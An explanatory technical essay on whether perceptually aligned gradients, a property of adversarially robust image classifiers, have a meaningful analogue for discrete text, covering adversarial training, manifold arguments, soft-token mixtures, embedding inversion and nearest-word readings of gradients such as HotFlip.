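# Whether perceptually aligned gradients have a meaningful analogue for discrete text

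## What perceptually aligned gradients are

Perceptually aligned gradients are a property of some image classifiers. An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each class, such as "dog" or "turtle". The gradient of a class score measures how fast the score would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter, and it can be displayed as a picture. This picture looks like static for an ordinary classifier, but people often see the outline of the object in it when the classifier was trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input images. If they keep changing the image in the direction of such a classifier's gradient, it starts to look like the class. Most of what researchers know about this comes from images. Text is harder because it consists of discrete symbols, which can't be changed by small amounts.

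### Gradients and adversarial training

The input gradient is the vector of rates at which a model's output changes as each number in its input changes. The output may be a class score or the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the gradient has 150,528 entries, one for each colour value of each pixel. It has the same shape as the image, so it makes sense to view it as an image.

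The same gradient is a recipe for breaking the classifier. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took the sign of each entry of the loss gradient, multiplied it by a tiny step ε and added it to the image:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the loss for the correct label y. In the best-known example, reproduced in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), x is a photograph of a panda. The step ε is 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can store. People still see the same panda, but the classifier labels it "gibbon". The added pattern is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image an adversarial example. Such a small step is enough because the changes to individual pixels add up. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the step changes it by ε times the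 sum of the absolute weights, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

Adversarial training means making such perturbations during training and teaching the model to classify the perturbed images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits, and the network's error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The usual modern version looks for model parameters θ that keep the worst case small:

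minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner maximum has no exact solution for a deep network, so people approximate it with projected gradient descent. They take many small steps along the gradient, moving the image back to within ε of the original whenever it goes beyond that distance. Below, a robust model means one whose output changes little under such small perturbations.

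### The same quantities for a sentence

A model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative receives the sentence "The film was dull." as tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary of words, parts of words and symbols. The tokens here might be "The", "film", "was", "dull" and the full stop. Each token can be written as a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying that vector by a large table picks out one row, called the token's embedding. The embedding is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the model uses it for all further computation.

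After the lookup, the review classifier does only ordinary arithmetic on continuous numbers, so it has an input gradient too. For "dull", the gradient is a vector with one entry for each number in the embedding, giving the rate at which the "negative" score changes as that number changes. It is no harder to compute than an image gradient. But each entry in an image gradient describes the effect of making a pixel brighter or darker, and a reader could not recognise any such meaning in the 412th entry of the gradient for "dull".

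### How the phenomenon came to light

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) mainly studied how making a classifier robust loses some accuracy on unperturbed images. They trained ordinary and robust classifiers on handwritten digits, small photographs and a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then displayed the loss gradients. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other features that matter to a human viewer. The gradient values were only scaled and clipped for display.

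Tsipras and colleagues next followed the gradient much further than any perturbation used in training. With an ordinary classifier, the image became noisy but its subject stayed recognisable, whereas with a robust classifier it often turned into something people could take for a member of another class. They called these experiments "only exploratory".

They also gave a toy model of why robust and ordinary classifiers might differ. Suppose one input feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and a great many others are mostly noise but weakly correlated with the label. A classifier that averages the weak features is right more than 99% of the time, because the noise cancels out. An attacker who shifts every weak feature slightly against the label reverses the average, and accuracy drops below 1%. Adversarial training on the same data yields a classifier that relies on the strong feature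 and is 95% accurate with or without the attack. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, so it is spread thinly across the weak features in the averaging classifier and concentrated on the strong feature in the robust one. In photographs, edges would presumably be the strong feature, though the toy model can't establish that.

Later theory is consistent with this. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) analyses very wide two-layer networks in the limit of very small perturbations. In this setting, if the attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, adversarial training amounts to penalising the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, much like the sum in the panda example. The penalty pushes most entries toward zero, which explains why the gradients look clean but does not by itself explain why the remaining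 entries trace a dog.

Ordinary training, by contrast, puts few constraints on the gradient. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can arbitrarily alter a standard classifier's gradients without changing its loss or accuracy. This is possible because class probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same function of the image to every score changes each score's gradient but not the predictions. It is therefore not very surprising that an ordinary classifier's gradient doesn't look like anything recognizable.

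Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this observation to generate and edit images. To make an image of a given class, they drew a starting image from a normal distribution fitted to the training images of that class. Then they followed the gradient of one robust classifier toward the class, within a fixed distance of the start. The same procedure filled in missing parts of photographs, sharpened low-resolution ones and turned horses into zebras. On ImageNet the results beat BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, on the Inception Score (259.0 against 233.1), which rewards images that a separate classifier labels confidently. They did far worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance (36.0 against 7.4), which compares generated images with real ones and where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the two measures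 disagree because their images are in effect adversarial examples, which tend to produce confident predictions in other classifiers as well. The Fréchet Inception Distance is probably the fairer measure, and by it the images were recognisable but well short of realistic.

They also report that some of their robust classifiers for horses and zebras had learned cues such as the background instead of the animal. Following the gradient then gave no meaningful translation, because a robust gradient can only bring out features that the classifier uses.

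These results did not show whether the effect came from robustness in general or from adversarial training in particular. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its output over many copies of the image with random noise added. They trained their main network on noisy images but not on adversarial ones. Following its gradient, averaged over 20 noisy copies at each step, produced images that resembled the target class but often lacked overall coherence. A synthesised solar dish, for example, came out as several overlapping dishes. The procedure tended to produce one whole object when the smoothing noise was higher and scattered pieces when it was lower.

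A network seems to need only a little robustness for its gradients to look aligned. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained a network on small photographs with perturbations of at most 1/255 per colour value. Its gradients looked aligned, even though it got only 4.53% of images right under an attack eight times larger than its training perturbations, compared with 47.37% for a network trained on perturbations of that size. On clean images, it was as accurate as an ordinary network (about 91%).

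### Three phenomena under one name

By 2023 the term covered several things. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, credit Kaur and colleagues with coining it and separate three findings:

- The gradient of a robust model, displayed as it is, highlights the features of the image that matter for the class and passes over irrelevant parts.
- Following the gradient for many steps generates images of a class.
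- Gradients averaged over noisy copies of an image look sharper than the plain gradient of an ordinary model.

Srinivas and colleagues treat all three as aspects of one phenomenon, which is reasonable because each concerns what people see in the gradient of a robust or smoothed model. The differences matter more for text, where a single gradient that highlights words, a long series of gradient steps that ends in a new sentence, and an average over noisy sentences are quite different things, and one of them could exist without the others.

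For years, researchers judged perceptual alignment by eye. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) noted that claims about human alignment rested mostly on visualisations, and that no one had yet done an in-depth study of robust models with human subjects. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, still call alignment a qualitative trait without a metric. They add that there is no single correct gradient to compare with, because there are countless ways to make a picture look more like a cat. They judge a model by following its gradient a long way and looking at the resulting image.

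Srinivas and colleagues measure perceptual alignment by comparing the input gradient with the score of the data distribution. Here "score" means the gradient of the data's log-probability, not a class score, and it points toward more probable images. They estimate it with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. They make the comparison with LPIPS, which measures image similarity using another network's internal activations and agrees well with human judgments. On small photographs, similarity to the score rises with robustness, peaks at an intermediate level and then falls, and the most robust models also lose accuracy. Their explanation is that well-aligned models respond mainly to changes that keep an image plausible. The metric is indirect because it uses the diffusion model in place of an ideal classifier and LPIPS in place of a human viewer.

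A model with readable gradients also doesn't necessarily classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time (48.6–51.3%). The average had to be half, because every answer matched exactly one of the two classifiers. The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which weren't used to make the images, are more informative. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

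### From alignment back to robustness

Ganz and colleagues asked whether, if robust training gives aligned gradients, training for aligned gradients also gives robustness. Using perturbed images would have made the test circular, so they trained without them. They kept the ordinary classification loss and added one term per class, which grows with the angle between the model's gradient for that class and a target gradient.

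The difficulty is getting the targets. Their simplest choice was the vector from the current image to an arbitrary training image of the relevant class. Their more principled choice used a diffusion model. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of log p(class | image) equals the score of images of that class minus the score of images in general, and a diffusion model can estimate both scores.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the ordinary network's accuracy under attack was 0%. Training with diffusion-based targets raised this to 55.39%, close to the 60.82% that adversarial training reached against the same attack. Accuracy on clean images fell from 93.61% to 78.56%. Giving the alignment term more weight made the gradients look better and the model more robust.

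This is good evidence that the link runs both ways. However, training gradients to point toward a single arbitrary image already gave 46.63% accuracy under attack, so part of the benefit may come from constraining the gradient at all, rather than from pointing it in a direction that people find meaningful.

### Four conditions for a text analogue

*Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment that applies the recipe to sentence classification, using the difference between the model's internal vectors for two sentences as the target gradient. Nobody can see whether such a gradient resembles the class, so text needs another standard. The image papers do not supply one. The four conditions below are a proposal that draws on their results, and a candidate should meet all four to count as an analogue.

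1. It comes from the model's local sensitivity, meaning how the output changes when the input changes a little. A model's written explanation of its own answer does not qualify, however sensible it sounds.

2. People can read it. For text that would mean words, a sentence or an edit that readers connect with the class whose score it raises. Readers who don't know the intended class should be the judges, since anyone can find a few striking examples.

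3. Its readability comes from the model and not from the decoding step. Turning a vector into words takes some procedure, and a procedure that can only output words will output words even for a random vector. Images offer a clean comparison here: as Kaur and colleagues recount, earlier attempts to draw a class from an ordinary network needed explicit regularisers, extra terms that push the result toward a natural-looking picture, and robust networks did without them. A simple check for text is to feed the decoder random vectors and see whether the output reads just as well.

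4. It differs between robust and ordinary models under the same procedure. The difference need not grow steadily with robustness, given the mildly robust networks of Aggarwal and colleagues and the peak that Srinivas and colleagues found. If an ordinary text model gives equally readable results, though, the candidate may still be a useful way to inspect models, but it is not the phenomenon that Tsipras and colleagues saw in images.

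## Why a gradient step on an embedding does not lead to another word

The leading explanation of perceptually aligned gradients assumes that natural images form a smooth surface inside the much larger space of all pixel grids. Srinivas and colleagues proposed it in the same paper in which they compared gradients with the score of the data. The words of a vocabulary don't form such a surface, so the explanation doesn't apply directly to text. Allowing mixtures of words provides a surface, but the explanation still doesn't distinguish readable gradients from unreadable ones. Text could still have an analogue, since readable gradients might arise for some other reason.

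### The geometric explanation for images

Most grids of pixels look like static. A few look like photographs, and gradual changes, such as a dog turning its head slightly or the light fading, lead from one photograph to another. A set like this is a manifold if it looks flat up close, as the Earth's surface does to someone standing on it. The tangent space at a point is that flat piece, made up of the directions in which one can start moving without leaving the manifold. On the Earth's surface these are the compass directions, and straight up is perpendicular to all of them. Turning the dog's head changes a photograph in a tangent direction, whereas adding faint speckle takes it off the manifold.

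Srinivas and colleagues define two properties of a model f at an image x, each in terms of a ratio. Let g be the input gradient, and let P be the projection that keeps only the tangent part of a vector. On-manifold gradient alignment depends on how much of the gradient points away from the manifold:

‖g − Pg‖² / ‖g‖²

A ratio of 0 means that the gradient lies entirely in the tangent space, and a ratio of 1 that it is entirely perpendicular. Relative off-manifold robustness depends on how the model responds to random noise u, whose perpendicular part is u_off:

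average of [f(x + u_off) − f(x)]² / average of [f(x + u) − f(x)]²

Here a low ratio means that the model is mostly insensitive to changes that would turn a photograph into something else. They state in Theorem 1 that the two ratios are equal for normally distributed noise as its size shrinks to zero.

For tiny noise u, the model's output changes by the dot product g · u, where g is the gradient. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the average of (g · u)² is σ²‖g‖². Keeping only the noise perpendicular to the manifold gives σ²‖g − Pg‖², where Pg is the part of g along the manifold. Dividing the second average by the first cancels σ² and leaves the alignment ratio, ‖g − Pg‖²/‖g‖². Suppose the manifold is the horizontal axis of a plane and the gradient is (3, 4). The perpendicular part is 4, so the alignment ratio is 16/25, or 0.64, and vertical noise accounts for 64% of the model's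 squared response to small noise. If training changes the gradient to (3, 0.5), both the alignment ratio and the share due to vertical noise fall to about 0.03.

Nothing in the theorem concerns what people can recognise. To get from a tangent gradient to a readable one, Srinivas and colleagues consider an ideal classifier, which knows exactly how probable each image is within each class. By Bayes' rule, with equally common classes, its gradient is

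∇ log p(i | x) = ∇ log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j)

Suppose that the background of a picture is independent of whether the picture shows a cat or a dog. The background then contributes the same amount to every ∇ log p(x | j), and because the probabilities p(j | x) add up to 1, it cancels out, leaving only the animal. Srinivas and colleagues call the informative part of an image the signal, and they hypothesise that people find gradients meaningful exactly when the gradients lie on the manifold of signals. In datasets where the background is correlated with the class, even the ideal gradient would include the background.

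Srinivas and colleagues also need to explain why robust training should produce off-manifold robustness, since the training uses no information about where the manifold is. One way to make a model robust is to penalise the squared length of its gradient, and this penalty splits into a part tangent to the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. Shrinking the tangent part makes classification harder, because the model has to respond to the differences between real photographs. Shrinking the perpendicular part doesn't, so the model should lose its perpendicular sensitivity first. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this.

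Their measurements do fit it. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and used it to estimate a 128-dimensional tangent space at each CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values. Then they perturbed the images by a fixed amount, either within the tangent space or perpendicular to it. Ordinary classifiers reacted more strongly to the perpendicular changes. As training put more weight on robustness, that reaction fell steadily, while the reaction to tangent changes stayed roughly constant. With still more weight, both reactions fell, and so did accuracy. Similarity to the score peaked before that drop, in models that were already insensitive to perpendicular changes but still responded to tangent ones.

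In another experiment, they placed a letter A above or below a handwritten digit. An ordinary classifier reacted less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the gap was much larger for a robust classifier. This is reasonably good evidence for images, although the tangent space was itself estimated by a network.

### At a token there is nowhere to go

Under the same definitions, however, the tangent space at the word "dull" in a film review contains only the zero vector. The vocabulary points, which are the embeddings of actual tokens, form a finite set. GPT-2 has 50,257 of them in a space of 768 dimensions. Each one sits in a small ball that contains no other, so every path away from "dull" immediately passes through points that belong to no token. The same is true of whole sentences, because the sequences of ten GPT-2 tokens, of which there are about 10⁴⁷, are still a finite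 set of separate points.

With a zero tangent space, P turns every vector into zero. For any nonzero gradient,

‖g − Pg‖² / ‖g‖² = ‖g‖² / ‖g‖² = 1

All noise is now off-manifold, so the robustness ratio is also 1. Theorem 1 remains true but reduces to 1 = 1. The ratio is the same for a robust review classifier, an ordinary one and one with random weights, so it can't meet the fourth condition for an analogue, a difference between robust and ordinary models.

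Digital images are discrete too, since each colour value in an ordinary image file takes one of 256 levels. Strictly speaking, they are also isolated points with a zero tangent space. But a photograph has a vast number of neighbours one level away in some pixel, and nearly all of them look like the same photograph, so a smooth surface is an excellent approximation. Taking a small gradient step on an image and rounding the result to the nearest permitted levels can give a slightly different image, whereas a small step from the embedding of "dull", rounded to the nearest token, gives "dull" again.

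The argument about training fails for text as well. For images, the need to classify keeps the tangent part of the gradient from shrinking, but at an isolated token, the data don't prevent any part of the gradient from shrinking. For example, a model's score for positive sentiment could be 3t² − 2t³ along a line from "dull" at t = 0 to "brilliant" at t = 1. The score is 0 at "dull" and 1 at "brilliant", so the model separates the words perfectly, but the slope, 6t − 6t², is zero at both. This model is very robust to small changes in either embedding, yet its gradient at either word doesn't show that swapping the words would reverse the classification. Real networks need not learn such a curve, but a gradient penalty encourages it, and the need to classify real sentences accurately doesn't counteract that effect.

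One could also treat tokens as samples from a hidden smooth surface, much as photographs sample the manifold of images. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested this idea on four open models by counting how many tokens lie within a given distance of each token. Doubling the distance should double the count on a smooth curve and quadruple it on a smooth sheet. Plotted against distance on logarithmic axes, the count should follow a straight line whose slope is the surface's dimension, so an abrupt change in slope is evidence against a smooth surface at that token.

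Robinson and colleagues rejected the hypothesis of a smooth surface at 68 tokens in GPT-2, 33 in Llemma 7B, 40 in Mistral 7B and 54 in Pythia 6.9B. The rejections are highly significant but cover only 0.10–0.14% of each vocabulary, which is less than the paper's title suggests. The estimated dimensions are stronger evidence against a single surface for the whole vocabulary. At short distances in GPT-2, a quarter of the tokens had an estimated dimension of 20 or less, and another quarter had 531 or more. The paper also cites earlier work that found tokens with a dimension of zero, which are isolated even by this looser standard. However, a rejection may reflect strong curvature instead of a true break, and a failure to reject is not evidence that a surface exists.

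A local surface remains possible for most tokens, but it wouldn't make the gradient much easier to read. Most points on a surface that passes through "dull" and "slow" are not words, whereas every point on the manifold of photographs is a photograph that anyone can look at.

### Allowing mixtures of tokens

A more promising fix is to relax the one-hot vector so that, instead of a single 1, it can hold any non-negative weights that add up to 1, for example 0.9 for "dull" and 0.1 for "slow". The set of all such weightings is the simplex, and actual tokens are its corners. The embedding table turns a weighting into the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings. Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026) point out in *Soft Teacher Forcing* that these averages fill exactly the convex hull of the embeddings, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. There are now points between tokens that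 the model can process without modification.

The gradient with respect to the weights has one entry per token, which is the dot product of the embedding gradient with that token's embedding. Because the weights must add up to 1, any changes to them must sum to zero. Subtracting the gradient's mean from every entry projects it onto the changes that sum to zero.

A model that reads the letters of DNA has a vocabulary of four tokens. If the gradient is (3, 1, 1, −1), its mean is 1, and subtracting the mean from each entry gives the corrected gradient (2, 0, 0, −2). The subtracted part, (1, 1, 1, 1), is perpendicular to every permitted move.

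The correction does not change any comparison between tokens. The estimated increase in output from replacing the second token with the first is 3 − 1 = 2 under the original gradient and 2 − 0 = 2 under the corrected one. Replacing the fourth with the first gives 4 either way. A swap moves weight from one token to another, so a constant subtracted from both entries cancels. The difference between the two entries is the first-order swap score, the usual basis for turning gradients into suggested words, so the correction does not change how the possible swaps are ranked.

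The alignment ratio does change. It is 4/12, or one third, for (3, 1, 1, −1) and zero for (2, 0, 0, −2). So the ratio can now differ between models, but two models with these gradients would score every swap the same way, and a reader would learn the same thing from both.

One can set the ratio to zero without changing what the model does, by subtracting the average embedding from every row of the embedding table and adding it back as a constant at every position of the input. The later layers receive the same numbers as before for every sentence and every mixture. But the gradient with respect to the mixture weights now has mean zero, so it lies within the simplex's tangent space. Since this can be done to any model without changing its behavior, the ratio can't explain why people would find one model's gradients readable and another's not.

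The convex hull of the token embeddings is no more useful than isolated points for comparing models. GPT-2 has 50,257 token embeddings in 768 dimensions. Unless they all happen to lie in a lower-dimensional flat slice of the space, their convex hull has all 768 dimensions, and every direction is a tangent direction at points inside it. The alignment ratio at those points is therefore 0 for every model, whereas for isolated points it was 1 for every model.

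Another difficulty arises at the corners, where all real text sits. At the corner for "dull", weight can only move from "dull" to other tokens, because no weight may fall below zero. If the second token in the example is the current one, following the corrected gradient (2, 0, 0, −2) would mean reducing the weight of the fourth token, which is already zero. The permitted directions form a wedge instead of a flat space, but the theorem's noise spreads equally in all directions.

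If the total weight that may move is limited, the direction in the wedge that raises the output fastest moves all of that weight to the token with the largest entry, here the first. Using the simplex therefore reduces to comparing tokens one at a time. That may well be a sensible way to read a text gradient, but it doesn't need the theorem about manifolds, and the theorem gives no reason to expect better results from robust models.

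### Whether points between words mean anything

The argument so far has treated the space between tokens as empty, but a language model might respond sensibly to a point halfway between "apples" and "bananas", even though no writer can type it. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, tested this by replacing the fruit in a question with blends of the two words' embeddings and recording the most probable next tokens of Llama 3 8B and five other models.

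Llama 3's answer to whether the blend was red shifted smoothly from "yes" to "no" as the blend moved from apples to bananas, while its answer to whether the blend was a fruit stayed "yes" throughout. The top answer for the blend's most common colour was "green" in the middle of the range, and three other models showed the same pattern fully or in part. Marro and colleagues conclude that these models treat the blend as a fruit in its own right.

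The smooth change from "yes" to "no" is weak evidence for that, since a network built from continuous functions must respond continuously. The answer "green" is more interesting, but it has a simpler explanation. Apples and bananas can both be green, so "green" may be a runner-up answer for each and become the top answer once "red" and "yellow" weaken.

*Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. Diffusion language models write text by filling in several blanks at once. Kawamura and colleagues gave four of these models, without retraining them, blends of the embedding for a blank and the embeddings of likely tokens. They compared the resulting predictions with two mixtures of what the model would have predicted from each embedding alone. The additive mixture averages the probabilities,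 and the multiplicative mixture averages their logarithms. The multiplicative mixture was closer in all four models. For LLaDA, its divergence from the actual predictions was 0.041, against 0.210 for the additive mixture.

A multiplicative mixture of distributions favours answers that are reasonably probable in all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "apples" gives red 70%, green 25% and yellow 5%, while "bananas" gives red 2%, green 20% and yellow 78%. Averaging the probabilities puts yellow first with about 42%, but averaging their logarithms puts green first, also with about 42%, which is more than either fruit gave it. Green can therefore become the top answer without a third fruit being involved. It is unknown whether Llama 3 combines embeddings this way, because Kawamura and colleagues studied a different kind of model.

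Marro and colleagues also ran a larger test with 50 pairs of objects and yes-or-no questions about their properties. In about 21% of the usable cases, at some point along the path, the probability of "yes" or "no" was at least 0.05 outside the range between its values at the two ends. The figure was 32% for Llama 3 and under 10% for Gemma 2. In most cases, the blend's answer stayed between the answers for the two real words or close to that range.

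Results from reasoning models are less encouraging. These models normally write out intermediate steps one token at a time. A technique called Soft Thinking instead feeds them the probability-weighted average of all candidate tokens at each step. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared the model's prediction from this average with its predictions from the most probable token alone and the second most probable token alone. The prediction from the average nearly matched the one from the most probable token, and was often about as different as possible from the one from the second most probable token.

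Much of that could be because each mixture was mostly one token. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) likewise found that replacing a mixture with its top token left the internal vectors of a 32-billion-parameter model almost unchanged, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. But the average entropy of their mixing weights was just 0.18 nats, about the entropy of a mixture that is 96% one token and 4% another. Such a mixture would be expected to behave much like its top token.

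In a better test, Wu and colleagues mixed two tokens with different meanings, using fixed weights of 0.6 and 0.4. They projected the model's internal vectors onto the vocabulary at each layer to see which continuations were still represented. Both tokens' continuations appeared in the first two or three layers, so the model did register the mixture. In later layers, the 0.6 token's continuations dominated and the other's faded.

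This is compatible with the smooth transitions that Marro and colleagues describe. They also measured how abruptly the answers changed along each path by dividing the steepest slope by the total change. On a path of length 1, an even change would score 1, and the average across models was 6.2. Much of the change in a typical answer therefore happens in a short stretch of the path, as it would if the model were switching from one word to the other.

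Training can also give points between tokens a clearer role. Fahes and colleagues fine-tuned models on blends of the correct token's embedding with the model's own weighted guesses. With Gemma 2 2B, this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 44.7% to 49.3%, although ordinary tokens were still the best input in most cases after training. The model's behaviour between words is thus regular enough to be useful, and is not a reason to dismiss a text gradient as meaningless. But a person has no way to see what a point between words stands for, whereas an image can be displayed on a screen.

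### Optimised vectors and the words nearest to them

These experiments also tested points on or near lines between chosen tokens, and there is no particular reason to expect a gradient to point along one. Even if it did, a step would have to cover at least half the distance to another token before that token became the nearest one, and the gradient is only guaranteed to be accurate for very small steps. An optimiser can move further by taking many steps and recomputing the gradient each time, as in image synthesis, but it may stop at a point that satisfies the objective without being close to the right word.

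In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried to recover ten-token passages of web text from the last-layer vectors of the smallest GPT-2 model, one position at a time. For each position, they adjusted a free vector in embedding space until the model's output vector came close to the target. To turn the free vector into a token, they then ran the nearest candidates through the model in order of distance and accepted the first that reproduced the target, or the nearest one if none did.

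This is inversion, the recovery of an input from what a model computes, and the conditions for it here are about as favourable as they can be. Earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues showed that, under conditions GPT-2 meets, no two token sequences give the same last-layer vectors, so there is only one right answer. The standard setting, with up to 1,000 optimisation steps and 2,000 candidates, still recovered only 66.9% of 450 passages exactly. At some positions the free vector fitted the target well, but the procedure chose the wrong token. At others the optimisation had not finished, so not every failure shows that a well-fitting vector can lead to the wrong token.

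The most frequent errors were on the most common tokens in English, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to crowding. Many common tokens have nearly parallel embeddings, so a tiny remaining error is enough to make the wrong token nearest. Names, technical terms and digits have embeddings farther from their neighbors, and the method recovered them more reliably. Crowding is a plausible explanation, but the evidence is counts of errors, and common tokens also appear more often, which gives them more chances to be recovered incorrectly. One wrong token also disturbs the recovery of those that follow, which is probably why about 150 failed passages contained 542 wrong tokens.

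A setting that used more compute recovered 97.5% of passages, and Słowikowski and Majewski take the increase as confirmation that most errors were near-misses that a longer list of candidates could fix. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the longer list. As the list grew from 2,000 to 10,000 candidates, the number of steps also doubled to 2,000, and the sample shrank from 450 passages to 200. In a separate test that kept the list at 2,000, taking 2,000 steps recovered about 84%, so the extra steps may account for around half of the improvement. The procedure could also check each of 10,000 candidates, a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so its success doesn't show that the vector was close to the right word.

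The best results came from SIPIT, an algorithm released by Nikolaou and colleagues that keeps the vector close to actual words. At every step, it projects the vector onto a token, tests that token and rules it out if it fails. SIPIT recovered all 100 passages in a shared set, at 0.65 seconds per token. The two settings of the continuous method recovered 73% and 96% of them, at 17.8 and 30.6 seconds per token. SIPIT uses the gradient to choose which tokens to try next, and the model's response to each real token to check whether the guess was right.

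That works because a wrong token is easy to detect. When Słowikowski and Majewski fed their recovered tokens back into GPT-2, the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed passages than for correct ones. There is no comparable check for a sentiment classifier, because many different words would raise its "negative" score and none of them is the correct reading of the gradient.

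## Reading a gradient by the nearest word

Reading a gradient at the word "good" as another word requires a rule for picking that word from the vocabulary. Researchers have used several similar-sounding rules that can return different words for the same gradient. A rule can also return sensible words for almost any gradient, in which case we learn little about the model from them. The most convincing readable results come from searches that test real words on the model, although it is debatable whether those words reflect the model or its training data.

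### One gradient, several words

Let e be the embedding of the current token, e′ the embedding of a candidate replacement, and g the gradient at e. Three rules are common:

- Take a step of size η along the gradient, to e + ηg, and pick the token whose embedding is closest to that point. Replacing an arbitrary vector by the closest token is nearest-token projection.
- Pick the token with the highest first-order swap score, g · (e′ − e), which estimates how much the output would rise if the candidate replaced the current token.
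- Divide the swap score by the distance ‖e′ − e‖ and pick the token with the highest result. This unit-length score depends on the direction in which the candidate lies but not on how far away it is.

Suppose a film-review classifier has a vocabulary of four words, each with an embedding of two numbers. The embedding of "good" is (1, 0), and the gradient of the "negative" score at "good" is (−1, 0.5). The other three words compare as follows:

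| Candidate | Embedding | Swap score | Distance from "good" | Unit-length score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | (1.2, 0.2) | −0.1 | 0.28 | −0.35 |
| bad | (−1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| lamp | (0.5, 3.2) | 2.1 | 3.24 | 0.65 |

A step of 0.5 ends at (0.5, 0.25), where "good" is still the closest word. A step of 1.5 ends at (−0.5, 0.75), where "bad" is closest. A step of 40 ends at (−39, 20), where "lamp" is slightly closer than "bad" (a distance of 42.92 against 42.94). The swap score also puts "lamp" first, while the unit-length score puts "bad" first by a wide margin. The classifier and its gradient are the same throughout, so the differences come entirely from the rule.

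A little algebra shows how the rules are related. The squared distance from e + ηg to a candidate is

‖e′ − e‖² − 2η g · (e′ − e) + η²‖g‖²

The last term is the same for every candidate, so the nearest token is the one with the largest value of

g · (e′ − e) − ‖e′ − e‖² / (2η)

This is the swap score minus a penalty for distance, and the step size sets the penalty. When the step is small enough, the penalty is so large that the current word is always nearest, because vocabulary points are isolated. As the step grows, the penalty shrinks towards zero, leaving only the swap score. In the example, "good" is nearest for steps below 1, "bad" for steps between 1 and about 32, and "lamp" beyond that. The unit-length score penalises distance by division instead of subtraction.

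In the text example, doubling the step can change the nearest word from "good" to "bad", or from "bad" to "lamp". Images don't require a comparable choice of step size, because doubling an image gradient before displaying it only increases the picture's contrast. Tsipras and colleagues only had to scale and clip their gradients.

One could settle the matter by trying "bad" and "lamp" each in the sentence and seeing which raises the "negative" score more. This is a sound test of faithfulness, because the swap score is only a straight-line estimate over what may be a long distance. But the answer then comes from the model's response to real words, and the gradient has only supplied a shortlist.

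### Swap scores in practice

The swap score became popular as a way to attack text classifiers with little computation. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) mainly uses a classifier that reads news articles character by character. It computes swap scores from the gradient with respect to the one-hot vectors, so one forward and one backward pass give an estimate for every single-character change. Exact values would require a separate forward pass for each change.

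On one-hot vectors, every swap has the same length, √2, because it removes one 1 and adds another. Dividing by length therefore leaves the ranking by swap score unchanged. In embedding space, "lamp" is farther from "good" than "bad" is, and dividing by length reverses their order. Whether "lamp" or "bad" is the better reading thus depends on which space is used to measure distance, and the model doesn't determine that choice.

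The attack was very effective. In an article about the South African township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the classifier from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%. People barely noticed such changes, and their median accuracy at sorting the articles fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%. This is ideal for an attacker but a poor reading of the gradient, because a reader would see no connection between a capital P in "mood" and science.

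Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained a classifier on such altered articles, which cut the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. They compared the classifiers only on error rates and attack success, so their results don't show whether the more robust classifier's highest-scoring changes made more sense to people.

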